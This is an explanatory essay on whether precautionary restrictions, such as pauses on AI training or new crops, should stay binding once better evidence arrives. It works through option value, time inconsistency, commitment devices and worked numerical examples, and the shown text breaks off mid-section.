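# Should precautionary restrictions still bind after better evidence arrives?

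## What does it mean to bind a precautionary restriction in advance?

A precautionary restriction is a limit that a government or company places on an activity before anyone has established that it does harm, because the harm could be grave or irreversible. Examples include a moratorium on a new crop and a pause in training larger AI systems. The people who impose such a limit usually expect to learn more while it is in force, so they have to decide at the outset how free their successors should be to lift it.

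Next year's regulator will have results that today's regulator lacks, but may also want to lift the limit for reasons that have little to do with the danger, such as an election, an industry that has had a year to lobby, or a rival country that never stopped the restricted activity. Binding the restriction in advance prevents these pressures from influencing the decision, but it also prevents the regulator from acting on the new results.

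The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related problem in AI policy as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. A mistaken early measure does lasting damage only if later officials cannot or will not change it.

### Precaution and irreversibility

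The usual statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, a government may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The principle covers when to start such measures but includes no rule for when to end them.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) states that officials should keep a measure in place as long as the science remains incomplete or inconclusive and the risk still looks too high to impose on society. They should also review the measure periodically as the science advances. The Commission relies on a World Trade Organization agreement about food safety and animal and plant health, which lets a country adopt provisional measures on thin evidence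 if it keeps looking for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. On the Commission's reading, "provisional" refers to the state of knowledge rather than to a time limit.

Under the official European version of the precautionary principle, officials are meant to revise each measure as they learn more, not commit to keeping it. But the Commission also calls the choice of an acceptable level of risk "eminently political", so two reviewers with the same science can properly reach different conclusions. Who has to produce that science also varies. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the European Union's official summary, consumers and their associations must usually demonstrate that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, and authorities acting under the principle may, case by case, require a producer to prove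 the absence of danger. Where they do, the evidence for lifting a restriction will tend to come from the party that would gain most from lifting it.

An action or harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or can undo it only at great cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of irreversibility in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). He takes one from environmental economics, in particular from a 1974 article by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They imagined authorities who must either preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, before they can assess the costs and benefits. Since a preserved forest can still be logged later but logging can't be undone, it is worth giving something up to wait. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives its option value. Fisher later wrote that option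 value exists when future costs and benefits are uncertain, time may reduce that uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible.

Sunstein's other idea comes from environmental ethics. People who mourn the loss of a species mean that they have lost something unique that no sum of money can match. This claim is about the kind of loss and would hold even if there were nothing left to learn.

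Much of the economic case for precaution rests on option value, which also weakens the case for binding a restriction. Arrow and Fisher argue for the cautious choice because it is the reversible one, so a regulator who makes a restriction hard to lift loses some of that advantage. Sunstein adds that irreversible losses often result both from restricting and from not restricting: money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and a country that burns less coal may build nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks of their own.

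### Tying one's own hands

A pre-commitment is a decision taken now that makes a later choice impossible or harder to make. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, the philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007) reports a stricter definition from the political theorist Jon Elster, under which an agent commits by acting today so that tomorrow's options are a proper subset of those that would otherwise have been available. If a regulator could otherwise have chosen tomorrow between keeping and lifting a restriction, a commitment in Elster's sense leaves only the option of keeping it. Public restrictions seldom go that far. A legislature can repeal its own statute, and most commitments make a choice harder without removing it.

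The classic image of binding oneself in advance comes from book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, quoted here from the translation in the Perseus digital library. Ulysses has learned from the goddess Circe that the Sirens' singing is dangerous, but he wants to hear it anyway. He has his men lash him to the mast, stops their ears with wax, and orders them to bind him "more tightly still" if he begs for release. The Sirens promise that whoever listens will sail on wiser, because they can tell him everything that is going to happen in the world. He signals to be freed, two of the crew tighten the ropes, and the men untie him once the ship is out of hearing.

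The rope and the mast are a commitment device, the arrangement that gives a pre-commitment its force. For a technology restriction, the device might be a statute, an independent agency or a financial penalty. Ulysses's problem was simpler than a regulator's in one respect, because Circe had already told him what the danger was. He had no reason to think that anything in the song would make it wise to stay. A regulator who restricts a poorly understood technology lacks that knowledge. News that arrives later may be a temptation to lift a restriction that is still needed, or it may be a sound finding that the danger never existed.

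Verbeek compares two people who foresee that their preferences will change. Ulysses, walking home from the office, knows that he will want to go into a bar called the Sirens when his friends call out to him. He has reason to bind himself because he distrusts the judgement he will have outside the bar. Mark is an eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. He has no reason to bind himself, because what is good for him will really have changed by the time he is sixteen. A foreseen change of mind is therefore a reason for commitment only if there is also reason to distrust the later judgement. Economists use the term time inconsistency for the troubling case, in which a plan that was best when made is no longer the one its maker or successor wants to carry out, although nothing unforeseen has happened. The term does not cover a regulator who changes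 course because a test came back clean, since the regulator is responding to new evidence.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explains how such devices work. He describes commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice" and gives the example of a house sale. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Simply claiming that $16,000 is the limit would not convince the seller. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 on any price above $16,000, the claim becomes true, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling finds the same effect when an agent's instructions cannot be changed in time, when an executive negotiates within limits set by Congress, and when a negotiator has publicly staked a reputation on a position.

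The house sale also shows how a commitment can fail, since the seller can look for the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet called off. A commitment device is weak if whoever can release it is willing to do so, whether that is a friend holding a stake, an agency or a court.

In the essay on bargaining, people bind themselves to influence somebody else. Schelling later lectured on people who bind themselves against their own future wishes, such as a smoker who wants to quit. Schelling (1982) points out in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that the law enforces promises to other people but not promises to oneself, because the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. People who make promises to themselves can therefore release themselves at any time. A company that writes its own safety policy is in much the same position if no outside party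 is entitled to enforce it.

Schelling was unsure that the law should go further, and one of his reasons applies directly to precautionary restrictions. Suppose a smoker has arranged to pay a forfeit if anyone catches him smoking. Then someone develops a harmless tobacco, or new research finds that some people are not susceptible to the hazard and that he is one of them. He now wants to smoke, for a good reason, but he has deliberately made the arrangement impossible to escape. Any exit would have to release him in this case but not when he merely craves a cigarette. Schelling also worries that the wrong self may do the binding first. An earlier decision-maker can be frightened or badly advised, and is not wiser just because they decided first.

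### Fixed rules, contingent rules and discretion

People debating whether to pause or limit AI often confuse three arrangements that treat later evidence differently. A fixed rule keeps the same terms regardless of later evidence. A contingent rule states in advance which evidence will lift, loosen or tighten it. Discretion leaves the later decision-maker free to choose again on any grounds.

Each can be a pause, staged scaling, or a capability threshold. Staged scaling means increasing the size or use of a technology in steps, each allowed only after a check. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which further safeguards or a halt are required. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its 2023 scaling policy on such levels. The entries below are invented examples.

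| | Fixed rule | Contingent rule | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No training above a set size for three years, whatever research finds | No training above that size until systems pass a named test | Training stops now, and the minister decides when it resumes |
| Staged scaling | Each step has the same size and needs the same check, whatever earlier steps revealed | Good results at one step allow a larger next step, by a published formula | The regulator decides after each check how large the next step may be |
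| Capability threshold | The level and the response to it never move | Named findings raise or lower the level by a stated amount | The company or regulator redraws the level when it sees fit |

The labels people use are a poor guide to which arrangement they have. A three-year pause ends on the appointed day even if researchers have just found something alarming, though it may look flexible because it is short. A pause "until the technology is safe" is contingent only if somebody has written down which test counts and what result passes. Otherwise, the decision to end it is discretionary.

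Capability thresholds cause a different confusion because they always respond to one kind of evidence, the measurement of a system's capabilities, but can still be fixed with respect to the danger. A fixed threshold stays where it was even if researchers later discover that the ability in question is harmless, or that much weaker systems are already dangerous. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a moving alternative modelled on the Basel III rules for banks, in which safety requirements tighten when an index of AI capabilities rises quickly and relax in calmer periods. It argues, in part, that developers can time their releases around a fixed line more easily than around a moving one. This is a contingent rule because the index and the response are both set in advance, although it mainly tracks the speed of progress rather than the harm itself.

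Rules also differ in what they hold constant. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) observes that rules setting the share of computing power for safety research fix the dates and let the risk vary, whereas keeping a promise to cap risk may mean letting the dates slip. The "adaptive speed limit" in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) is a contingent rule for staged scaling that economists have worked out formally.

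A restriction's form does not determine how firmly it binds. A contingent rule in a statute, with an independent agency to judge whether its test is met, may bind a government far more tightly than a fixed rule in a company's own policy binds the company. A fixed rule may also have an escape clause, which suspends the commitment in circumstances named beforehand, such as a war or a medical emergency. The more of those circumstances concern new evidence about the danger, the closer the fixed rule comes to a contingent one.

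### A numerical example

Suppose that a technology is safe with probability 0.8 and dangerous with probability 0.2. Proceeding yields 10 if it is safe and costs 100 if it is dangerous. Restriction yields 0 in either case. The expected value of proceeding today is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 8 − 20 = −12.

Restricting the technology is therefore right today, even though it is four times as likely to be safe as dangerous. Test results will arrive next year. We assume at first that delay does not reduce the value of a safe technology.

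Anyone who holds Sunstein's second idea of irreversibility may object to putting the harm and the benefit on one scale, as these numbers do. For a loss that money cannot match, 100 at best represents how much benefit a society would give up to avoid it.

The same arithmetic shows when a result favours lifting the restriction. If q is the probability of danger after the result, proceeding is worth 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q, which is positive only when q is below 1/11, about 9%. The restriction should therefore stay even if a result lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 15%.

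Now suppose a different official takes over and counts the harm as 30 instead of 100, perhaps because most of it would fall after the next election. For this official, proceeding today is worth 8 − 6 = 2, so they could lift the restriction before the test result arrives. After the test, they will lift it whenever q is below 1/4. If q turns out to be 5%, both officials would lift the restriction. If q turns out to be 15%, only the second would, and might well cite the same encouraging test as the reason.

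A fixed rule prevents both officials from acting on the result, while discretion allows both to act on it. A contingent rule would have to specify, before the test, which results bring q below 1/11, and somebody would still have to certify that such a result had come in. The political economist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) raises this difficulty in *Ulysses Unbound* by asking how the ship's crew know which Ulysses to trust.

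The question is whether a restriction that was right when the probability of danger was 0.2 should still hold after a test result lowers that probability below 1/11, and who may judge that it has.

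## What does binding cost when evidence is expected?

If the official who imposes a restriction stays in charge, keeps the same aims, and revises probabilities correctly as results come in, a promise to ignore next year's test can never help them. Without the promise, they can act on the result if it is useful and disregard it if it isn't.

### Why free information cannot hurt

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of this in 1967, but the idea is older. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note. *The Value of Knowledge*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, gives a short proof, which the earlier numerical example can illustrate.

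In that example the technology is dangerous with probability 0.2, yields 10 if safe and costs 100 if not. Suppose that next year's test clears 95% of safe technologies and 10% of dangerous ones. The chance that the technology is safe and passes is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The chance that it is dangerous and passes, a false clearance, is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. That leaves 0.04 for a safe technology that fails and 0.18 for a dangerous one that fails. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives this table:

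| | Lift the restriction | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Test clears the technology | 0.76 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.6 | 0 |
| Test does not clear it | 0.04 × 10 − 0.18 × 100 = −17.6 | 0 |
| Total | −12 | 0 |

An official who decides before the test must pick one column and accept its total, which is at best 0. An official who decides afterwards can pick the better entry in each row, which gives 5.6 + 0 = 5.6. Choosing row by row can never do worse, because the official can still pick the same column in both rows. It does better whenever the best action depends on the result. The same argument holds for any number of results and actions.

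A permanent ban, the strictest fixed rule, is therefore 5.6 worse than lifting the restriction only on a clear result. A perfect test would have been worth 8. This one loses 0.4 because it fails some safe technologies and 2 because it clears some dangerous ones. Even so, a clear result lowers the probability of danger to 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6%, well below the 1/11 below which lifting the restriction is worthwhile.

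A contingent rule that read "lift if the test clears the technology" would also earn 5.6. The argument counts against a contingent rule only if its drafters leave something out, for instance because nobody had thought of the kind of study that produces the decisive finding.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, made a similar comparison for pollution control over three periods. They compared a decision-maker who fixes the policy for all three periods at the start with one who chooses afresh each period and plans on learning more. The value of the information is the difference between what the two can expect to achieve. A third decision-maker, who revises the policy as information arrives but never expects more, makes the same first decision as the one who fixes everything at the start. Getting the first decision right therefore requires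 anticipating what there is to learn as well as staying flexible.

Good's result depends on several assumptions, which Skyrms spells out. Decision-makers must be certain that they will update correctly and then choose the best action by their present standards, so the result does not cover people whose aims change. The test must also leave the world as it was. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry, which uses it up. A field trial of an invasive organism could similarly cause the invasion it was meant to assess.

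Good's theorem also assumes that the decision-maker has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for handling them. Regulators often impose precautionary restrictions when they cannot defend a single probability such as 0.2. They then have no guarantee that free evidence is always worth having, but it does not follow that they would do better by committing to ignore it.

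### What delay changes

So far waiting has cost nothing. Now suppose that each year of restriction takes 1 off the benefit of a safe technology and leaves the harm from a dangerous one unchanged. Lifting after one year, if the test clears the technology, is now worth

0.76 × 9 − 0.02 × 100 = 4.84.

Releasing the technology today is still worth −12, so the official should wait for the test. Waiting a year is still better than a permanent ban unless the delay destroys more than about 7.4 of the 10 units of benefit.

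Delay also makes temporary commitments less valuable. If a statute fixes the pause at three years and the test result arrives after one, the official can't use the result until the pause ends. The policy is then worth 0.76 × 7 − 2 = 3.32. The two extra years reduce its value by 1.52 with no benefit, because the official learns nothing during them.

Suppose now that a second test, just as accurate and with independent errors, is due a year after the first. Waiting for both and lifting the restriction only if both are clear is worth 0.722 × 8 − 0.002 × 100, or about 5.58, which beats the 4.84 from lifting after the first. The official should therefore keep the restriction for another year even if the first result is clear. A third test would not be worth waiting for, because it could not change the decision. After two clear results, even a failure would leave the probability of danger at about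 4.7%, and with the benefit down to 7, the official would lift the restriction at any probability below 6.5%.

### How expected learning can justify restraint

The official in these calculations would restrict the technology even if no test were coming. Economists have been more interested in cases where expecting to learn more is the reason to restrict.

The other official from the earlier example counts the harm as 30 and so values releasing the technology today at 2. If no test were expected, this official would release it now, since a ban is worth 0 and releasing it a year later is worth 1.2. If a test is due next year, waiting for it is worth 0.76 × 9 − 0.02 × 30 = 6.24, so the official should restrict the technology until then.

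Restricting the activity while waiting for the test result makes sense here because the harm is irreversible. Suppose instead that the benefits and the harm both built up evenly over ten years and stopped whenever the activity stopped. The first year would have an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The official could allow the activity for that year and shut it down if the test result was bad, so there would be no reason to restrict it while waiting.

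This is the irreversibility effect, the idea behind the redwood example. Claude Henry and, separately, Arrow and Fisher described it in 1974. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* concludes that in such cases an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity to some degree. The effect does not depend on a dislike of risk, since both officials above only add up expected gains and losses.

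*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) splits the 6.24 value of waiting into two parts. The simple option value is the 1.2 that the second official could expect from releasing the technology next year even without a test. The remaining 5.04 is the quasi-option value, which comes from learning before deciding. The official should release today only if doing so is worth more than the two parts together, but it is worth only 2. Finance textbooks use "option value" for the net gain from waiting over immediate release, which here is 4.24.

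*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's book on cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the ignorance. The quasi-option value of a restriction therefore disappears once there is nothing more to learn, and the irreversibility effect supports the restriction only while useful evidence is still on the way.

Making a restriction permanent can even remove the original reason to impose it. For the second official, a temporary restriction is worth 6.24, immediate release is worth 2, and a permanent ban is worth 0. If the legislature offered only a permanent ban or immediate release, this official should choose release.

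### When better information argues for less restraint

For all-or-nothing choices like the ones above, the more a society expects to learn, the more cautious it should be in the meantime. Epstein (1980) proved this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* by noting that information is useful only to someone who has not yet taken the irreversible step. Better information therefore raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of going ahead unchanged.

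Most restrictions are a matter of degree, though, and the result is less certain for these. Epstein's planner, who decides how much farmland to pave for highways, paves less when better information is coming. But a household deciding how much of its wealth to spend does not always spend less, even though it cannot recover what it spends. A firm deciding how much capital to install may install more or less.

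This follows from Epstein's theorem. Better information makes the decision-maker's possible later beliefs more extreme in both directions. The effect on today's decision depends on how the value of a little more activity today varies with those beliefs. If the relationship is concave, so that its graph bends downwards, spreading the beliefs out lowers the average value, and the decision-maker should do less today. If it is convex, they should do more. If it is neither, the effect depends on the particular information.

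Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, turned this into a condition on attitudes to risk. In their model a society consumes a free good that may prove toxic. It consumes c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and a fraction δ of the first amount remains harmful. Each unit of the accumulated total, δc₁ + c₂, does damage x, which is uncertain at first. Researchers report on x before the society chooses c₂. Its second-period utility is

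v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)).

The question is whether a more informative report leads the society to consume less in the first period. The answer depends on two properties of v:

- Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly someone dislikes a small gamble.
- Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly someone saves more when future income becomes riskier.

Better information has two opposing effects on how much the society consumes now. It lets the society match later consumption to the true danger, so the society expects to be better off and has less reason to hold back now. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect, and its strength depends on A. But better information also makes the society's later exposure vary more with what the researchers report, which makes the future riskier. A prudent society prepares for that risk by consuming less now. This precautionary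 effect depends on P, and it outweighs the wealth effect if P is at least 2A.

The condition is exact when the risk is small or when the damage can take only two values, as with a technology that is either safe or dangerous. An answer that holds for risks of every shape exists only if v has hyperbolic absolute risk aversion, which means that 1/A is linear in consumption, 1/A = η + c/γ. Within this class, better information always reduces early consumption if γ is between 0 and 1. Gollier and colleagues proved that for any v outside the class, better information reduces early consumption in some cases and increases it in others.

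The most familiar members of the class have constant relative risk aversion, which corresponds to η = 0. Apart from a constant factor, these functions have the form v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and differentiating gives

A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c.

P exceeds 2A when γ + 1 is greater than 2γ, which means when γ is below 1. At γ = 1, where utility is logarithmic, the two effects cancel. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ ranging from 0.1 to 100, and explaining the high historical return on shares would require a value of around 30. If γ is above 1, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the suspect good today, at least if there is no irreversibility.

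To add irreversibility, they required that c₂ could not fall below zero, so the society could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In their simulations with γ = 0.5, moving from an uninformative report to a fairly informative one cut early consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to below 2 with it. With γ = 2, better information raised early consumption without the constraint. With the constraint, the two effects opposed each other, and consumption first fell slightly and then rose as the report became more informative.

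Some of the economists who developed the irreversibility effect thought this result made the effect look too limited. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argued that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold in a particular problem even where the condition fails. The two groups disagree partly because Gollier and colleagues were asking when better information of any kind leads to more caution, which is a demanding standard. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), Narain and colleagues still maintained that the effect is widespread, but found that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. With constant relative risk aversion, that unwillingness is the same thing as a high γ, so both groups find problems for the effect in much the same cases.

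The dispute is about how strict a restriction should be before the evidence arrives. In all of these models, the decision-maker is free to respond once it arrives, so none of them supports staying strict afterwards.

### Prevention can be irreversible too

The irreversibility effect also assumes that the society can drop its precautions at little cost. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, pointed out that this is often untrue of pollution control. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent. It may also want to spend less on control equipment, because it can't recover that money if the damage turns out to be slight. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reviews Kolstad's earlier work and reports that faster learning lowers initial emissions when precautions involve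 no such sunk costs. When part of the cost is sunk, faster learning can raise or lower initial emissions.

Pindyck's own model shows how large the second consideration can be. In it, a government can cut emissions permanently at a sunk cost, while the social cost of pollution changes unpredictably. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the government would make the cut as soon as its expected benefits matched its cost. Allowing for the option to wait multiplies the required level of damage by b/(b − 1), where b is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend, and annual volatility of 20%, b is 2, so the government should wait until pollution is twice as damaging as the ordinary test would require.

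A restriction on a technology creates sunk costs of the same kind. A laboratory that dismisses its research team cannot reassemble it within a week of a clear result. In the example, the second official gains 4.24 by waiting instead of releasing the technology today, so the restriction is worth imposing only if its sunk costs are below 4.24. Pindyck also cites Kolstad's finding that temporary emissions cuts do better than permanent ones.

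A commitment device deliberately adds to these losses by making the restriction harder to lift. An official with stable aims gains nothing in return, so any case for binding has to rest on doubts about the people who will decide later. Gollier and colleagues suggest as much at the end of their paper by proposing to study the precautionary principle as a safeguard against opportunism by decision-makers whom society cannot fully monitor.

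## Why might a later regulator relax a restriction too soon?

The calculations so far included only one official and assumed that nobody changed their behaviour because of what they expected the official to do next. Real restrictions apply to companies that plan ahead, and when those companies act on their guesses about future policy, even an official whose aims never change can gain from a binding promise.

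### Plans that unravel without a surprise

The standard account comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a policy consistent if the government picks the best available action in every period, taking past decisions as given and expecting later governments to choose the same way. They showed that a consistent policy generally gives a worse result than a plan the government could commit to at the start.

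Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. People build houses because they know the government will protect them. The government then pays for the dams, even though nobody has learned anything new and the government's goals haven't changed.

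For two periods, let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, and x₁ and x₂ what everyone else does. The government wants to maximise S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). Because people look ahead, x₁ is a function X₁ of both policies, while x₂ is a function X₂ of x₁ and both policies. When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past, so the government chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan made in advance satisfies a similar condition with one more term on the left:

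(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the effect of expected future policy on what people do today. The two conditions agree only if that effect is zero or if a change in x₁ does not affect S. Kydland and Prescott stress that the later government still weighs the whole future. It has no reason to count its policy's effect on earlier decisions, because people have already made them.

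The same thing can happen to a technology restriction. In the running example, proceeding yields 10 if the technology is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. Suppose that these figures include 5 spent on building a plant, and that a test has put the probability of danger at 12%. Before anyone builds, proceeding is worth 10 − 110 × 0.12 = −3.2, so the restriction should stay. Once companies have built the plant, the 5 has been spent whether or not the restriction is lifted, so lifting it is worth 1.8 more than keeping it. The official lifts it, and society ends up with −3.2 instead of the 0 it would have had if no one had built. Companies that would keep the profits and bear little of the harm therefore have a reason to build early. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the regulator may similarly lose the incentive to follow through as the technology advances.

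This argument still allows regulators to respond to evidence. Kydland and Prescott note that a plan can be a contingent rule, in which each decision depends on what people observe in the meantime.

### The carbon tax

Economists have worked out the environmental version most fully for carbon taxes. *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003) describes a government that sets a high tax so that firms will invest in low-carbon technology. After the firms have invested, the government can cut the tax to get cheaper energy, redistribute income or win votes, so firms that foresee the cut don't invest.

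Suppose a firm can spend €60 million on equipment that will avoid a million tonnes of emissions and costs almost nothing to run. At an announced tax of €80 a tonne, the equipment is worth buying because it saves the firm €80 million. Once the equipment is running, the government can cut the tax to €20 without raising this firm's emissions, and voters get lower bills. But if the firm expects the cut, it expects to save only €20 million, so it keeps its old plant and goes on polluting. The government would have done better if it had been unable to cut the tax.

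In *Credible carbon policy*, Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003) trace the problem of credible commitment to governments' multiple objectives, irreversible energy investments, and governments' freedom to go back on a commitment later, and they give examples from the energy policy of the time. In *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, Sprinz and Tørstad (2026) review 72 articles on long-term climate and environmental policy and still list credible commitment among the field's main themes.

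A developer that must pass a safety test before releasing a product is in the same position as the firm. If it expects the government to drop the requirement, it has less reason to pay for safety research, and the evidence needed to decide whether to lift the restriction may never be produced.

### Impatience, elections and lobbying

A regulator can also abandon a plan out of impatience when it gives special weight to the present. Economists model this by multiplying the value of everything after today by a factor β, which is below 1. Discounting each further year by the same proportion doesn't cause this problem, because the ranking of two future dates then stays the same as time passes.

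In the version of the example with two tests a year apart, each year of delay reduces the benefit by 1. If the first test clears the technology, lifting the restriction at once is worth 6.2, and waiting for the second test is worth 7.1. Today, both dates are in the future, so β reduces both values equally and the regulator plans to wait. When the first result comes in, only the second test is still in the future. With β at 0.8, waiting is now worth only 5.7, so the regulator lifts the restriction. The same happens for any β below about 0.87. The regulator can cite the favorable first result, but had originally planned to wait even after such a result.

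Elections can produce this pattern among politicians who are personally patient. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, model parties that take turns in office and value a dollar of public money more when they are the ones spending it. In their model of pollution policy,

β = 1 − (1 − s)Δ/b,

where s is the probability that the party will be in power at a later date, Δ is the extra value of a dollar to the party in office, and b measures the benefit of polluting. If s is 0.5 and Δ is 0.4b, β is 0.8, as in the example above. It falls further if power changes hands more often or if the parties disagree more about spending. Each government then hopes that its successors will be strict while putting off the cost itself. Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, adds that politicians who foresee this may invest in green technology,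 so that later politicians will find it easier to act sustainably.

A new government may also have different priorities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government until President Trump rescinded it. The case shows how easily a president can undo a predecessor's executive order. The change of president alone doesn't settle whether Trump had good reasons to rescind it.

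Companies lobby harder as they put more money at stake. The plant in the example changed the official's calculation, but it would also give its owners an investment to protect. A survey of research by Angelika von Dulong and colleagues, summarised by the Berlin School of Economics, describes how owners of power plants and other assets that climate policy would strand resist strict measures.

In *All or nothing*, Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020) model an energy sector in which lobbying or a need for revenue leads the government to depart from the carbon tax it announced, which strands assets. They find that if firms foresee this change, no moderate tax can last, and the government ends up with either no tax or one so high that nobody invests in fossil energy. The outcome depends on the lobbying power of those who own land and fossil resources, not that of the energy firms. The model covers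 only energy, but it suggests that a mild restriction may not be easier to keep than a severe one.

### Rivals who keep going

A pause can also become less attractive when a rival is catching up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop a technology. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. In the paper's "pacing profile", the firm that is behind always races. The leader races until its capability is a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until either safety knowledge or the rival catches up. The leader's pause can therefore end without any new information about safety.

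A rival's progress is harder to classify than an election. It changes the facts, because a restriction prevents less harm if someone else is about to release the same technology. But it is also easy to foresee when the restriction begins, and a company that wants to restart has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. Anthropic has cited competition in an argument about its own commitment to pause.

### Plans made without probabilities

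Even without temptation, people may reverse a plan after hearing news that they fully expected. This can happen when they cannot put a single probability on a danger, in which case Good's theorem does not cover them.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, use an urn of 120 balls to show how. Forty balls are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose you win 10 if someone draws a yellow ball, and may pick either black or red as a second winning colour. You judge each option by its worst case:

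- Black and yellow together might make up only a third of the balls, so picking black is worth 3.3.
- Red and yellow together always make up two thirds, so picking red is worth 6.7.

You plan to pick red. Before you have to choose, you learn that the ball is not yellow. The probability of black is now between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of red is between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, black is still worth 3.3 but red is worth nothing, so you switch to black. If you had foreseen the switch, you might have paid to avoid this information.

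Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this discredits the worst-case way of choosing. They argue that it makes sense for smokers to flush their cigarettes because they cannot argue a craving away, but that it is absurd for people to bind themselves against a way of thinking about uncertainty that they can change. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that people turn down news only because they cannot commit in advance to a response for each piece of it, not because they dislike information. If they could commit, hearing the news would never leave them worse off.

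Siniscalchi's reply suggests that regulators who are unsure of the probabilities, as many are when they impose a precautionary restriction, should decide beforehand how to respond to each test result. It gives them no reason to refuse the test. Lange and Treich (2008), in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy*, also discuss the difficulty of applying this kind of caution to decisions spread over time. The urn example gives no reason to expect the reversal to favour relaxing restrictions, so it could equally lead a regulator to keep a restriction that the original plan would have lifted.

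### How unreliable must the regulator be?

Suppose that with probability p the later regulator lifts the restriction whatever the test finds, and otherwise follows the test. Leave out the cost of delay. Following the test is worth 5.6 and lifting regardless is worth −12, so discretion is worth

5.6(1 − p) − 12p = 5.6 − 17.6p.

A permanent ban is worth 0, so it beats discretion once p exceeds 5.6/17.6, or about 32%. If a year's delay reduces the benefit by 1, as before, the threshold drops to about 27%. A regulator who is right more often than not can therefore still be worse than a ban, because lifting the restriction after a bad result is so harmful.

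A contingent rule that the regulator follows is worth 5.6 whatever p is, so it is better than both alternatives. But writing the rule down does not by itself prevent premature lifting. If the regulator evades the rule and lifts the restriction too soon with probability r, the rule is worth 5.6 − 17.6r. With p at 40%, discretion is worth −1.4, while a rule that cuts the chance of premature lifting to 10% is worth 3.8.

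Bans can fail too. If a later regulator overturns the ban with probability r, regardless of the test, the ban is worth −12r. The contingent rule is then better by 5.6(1 − r), which is positive unless failure is certain. So a ban can only be better if it is harder to evade than the contingent rule. It may well be, since a contingent rule requires someone to certify the test result, and that person can be pressed to certify the wrong one. Regulators with no wish to cheat may also lift a restriction too soon because they have biased beliefs about where a tipping point lies.

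### Regulators who hold on too long

A regulator may instead have an incentive to keep a restriction too long. When an approved medicine kills people, their families and reporters know whom to blame, but patients who die because a good medicine has not yet been approved seldom find out that it would have saved them.

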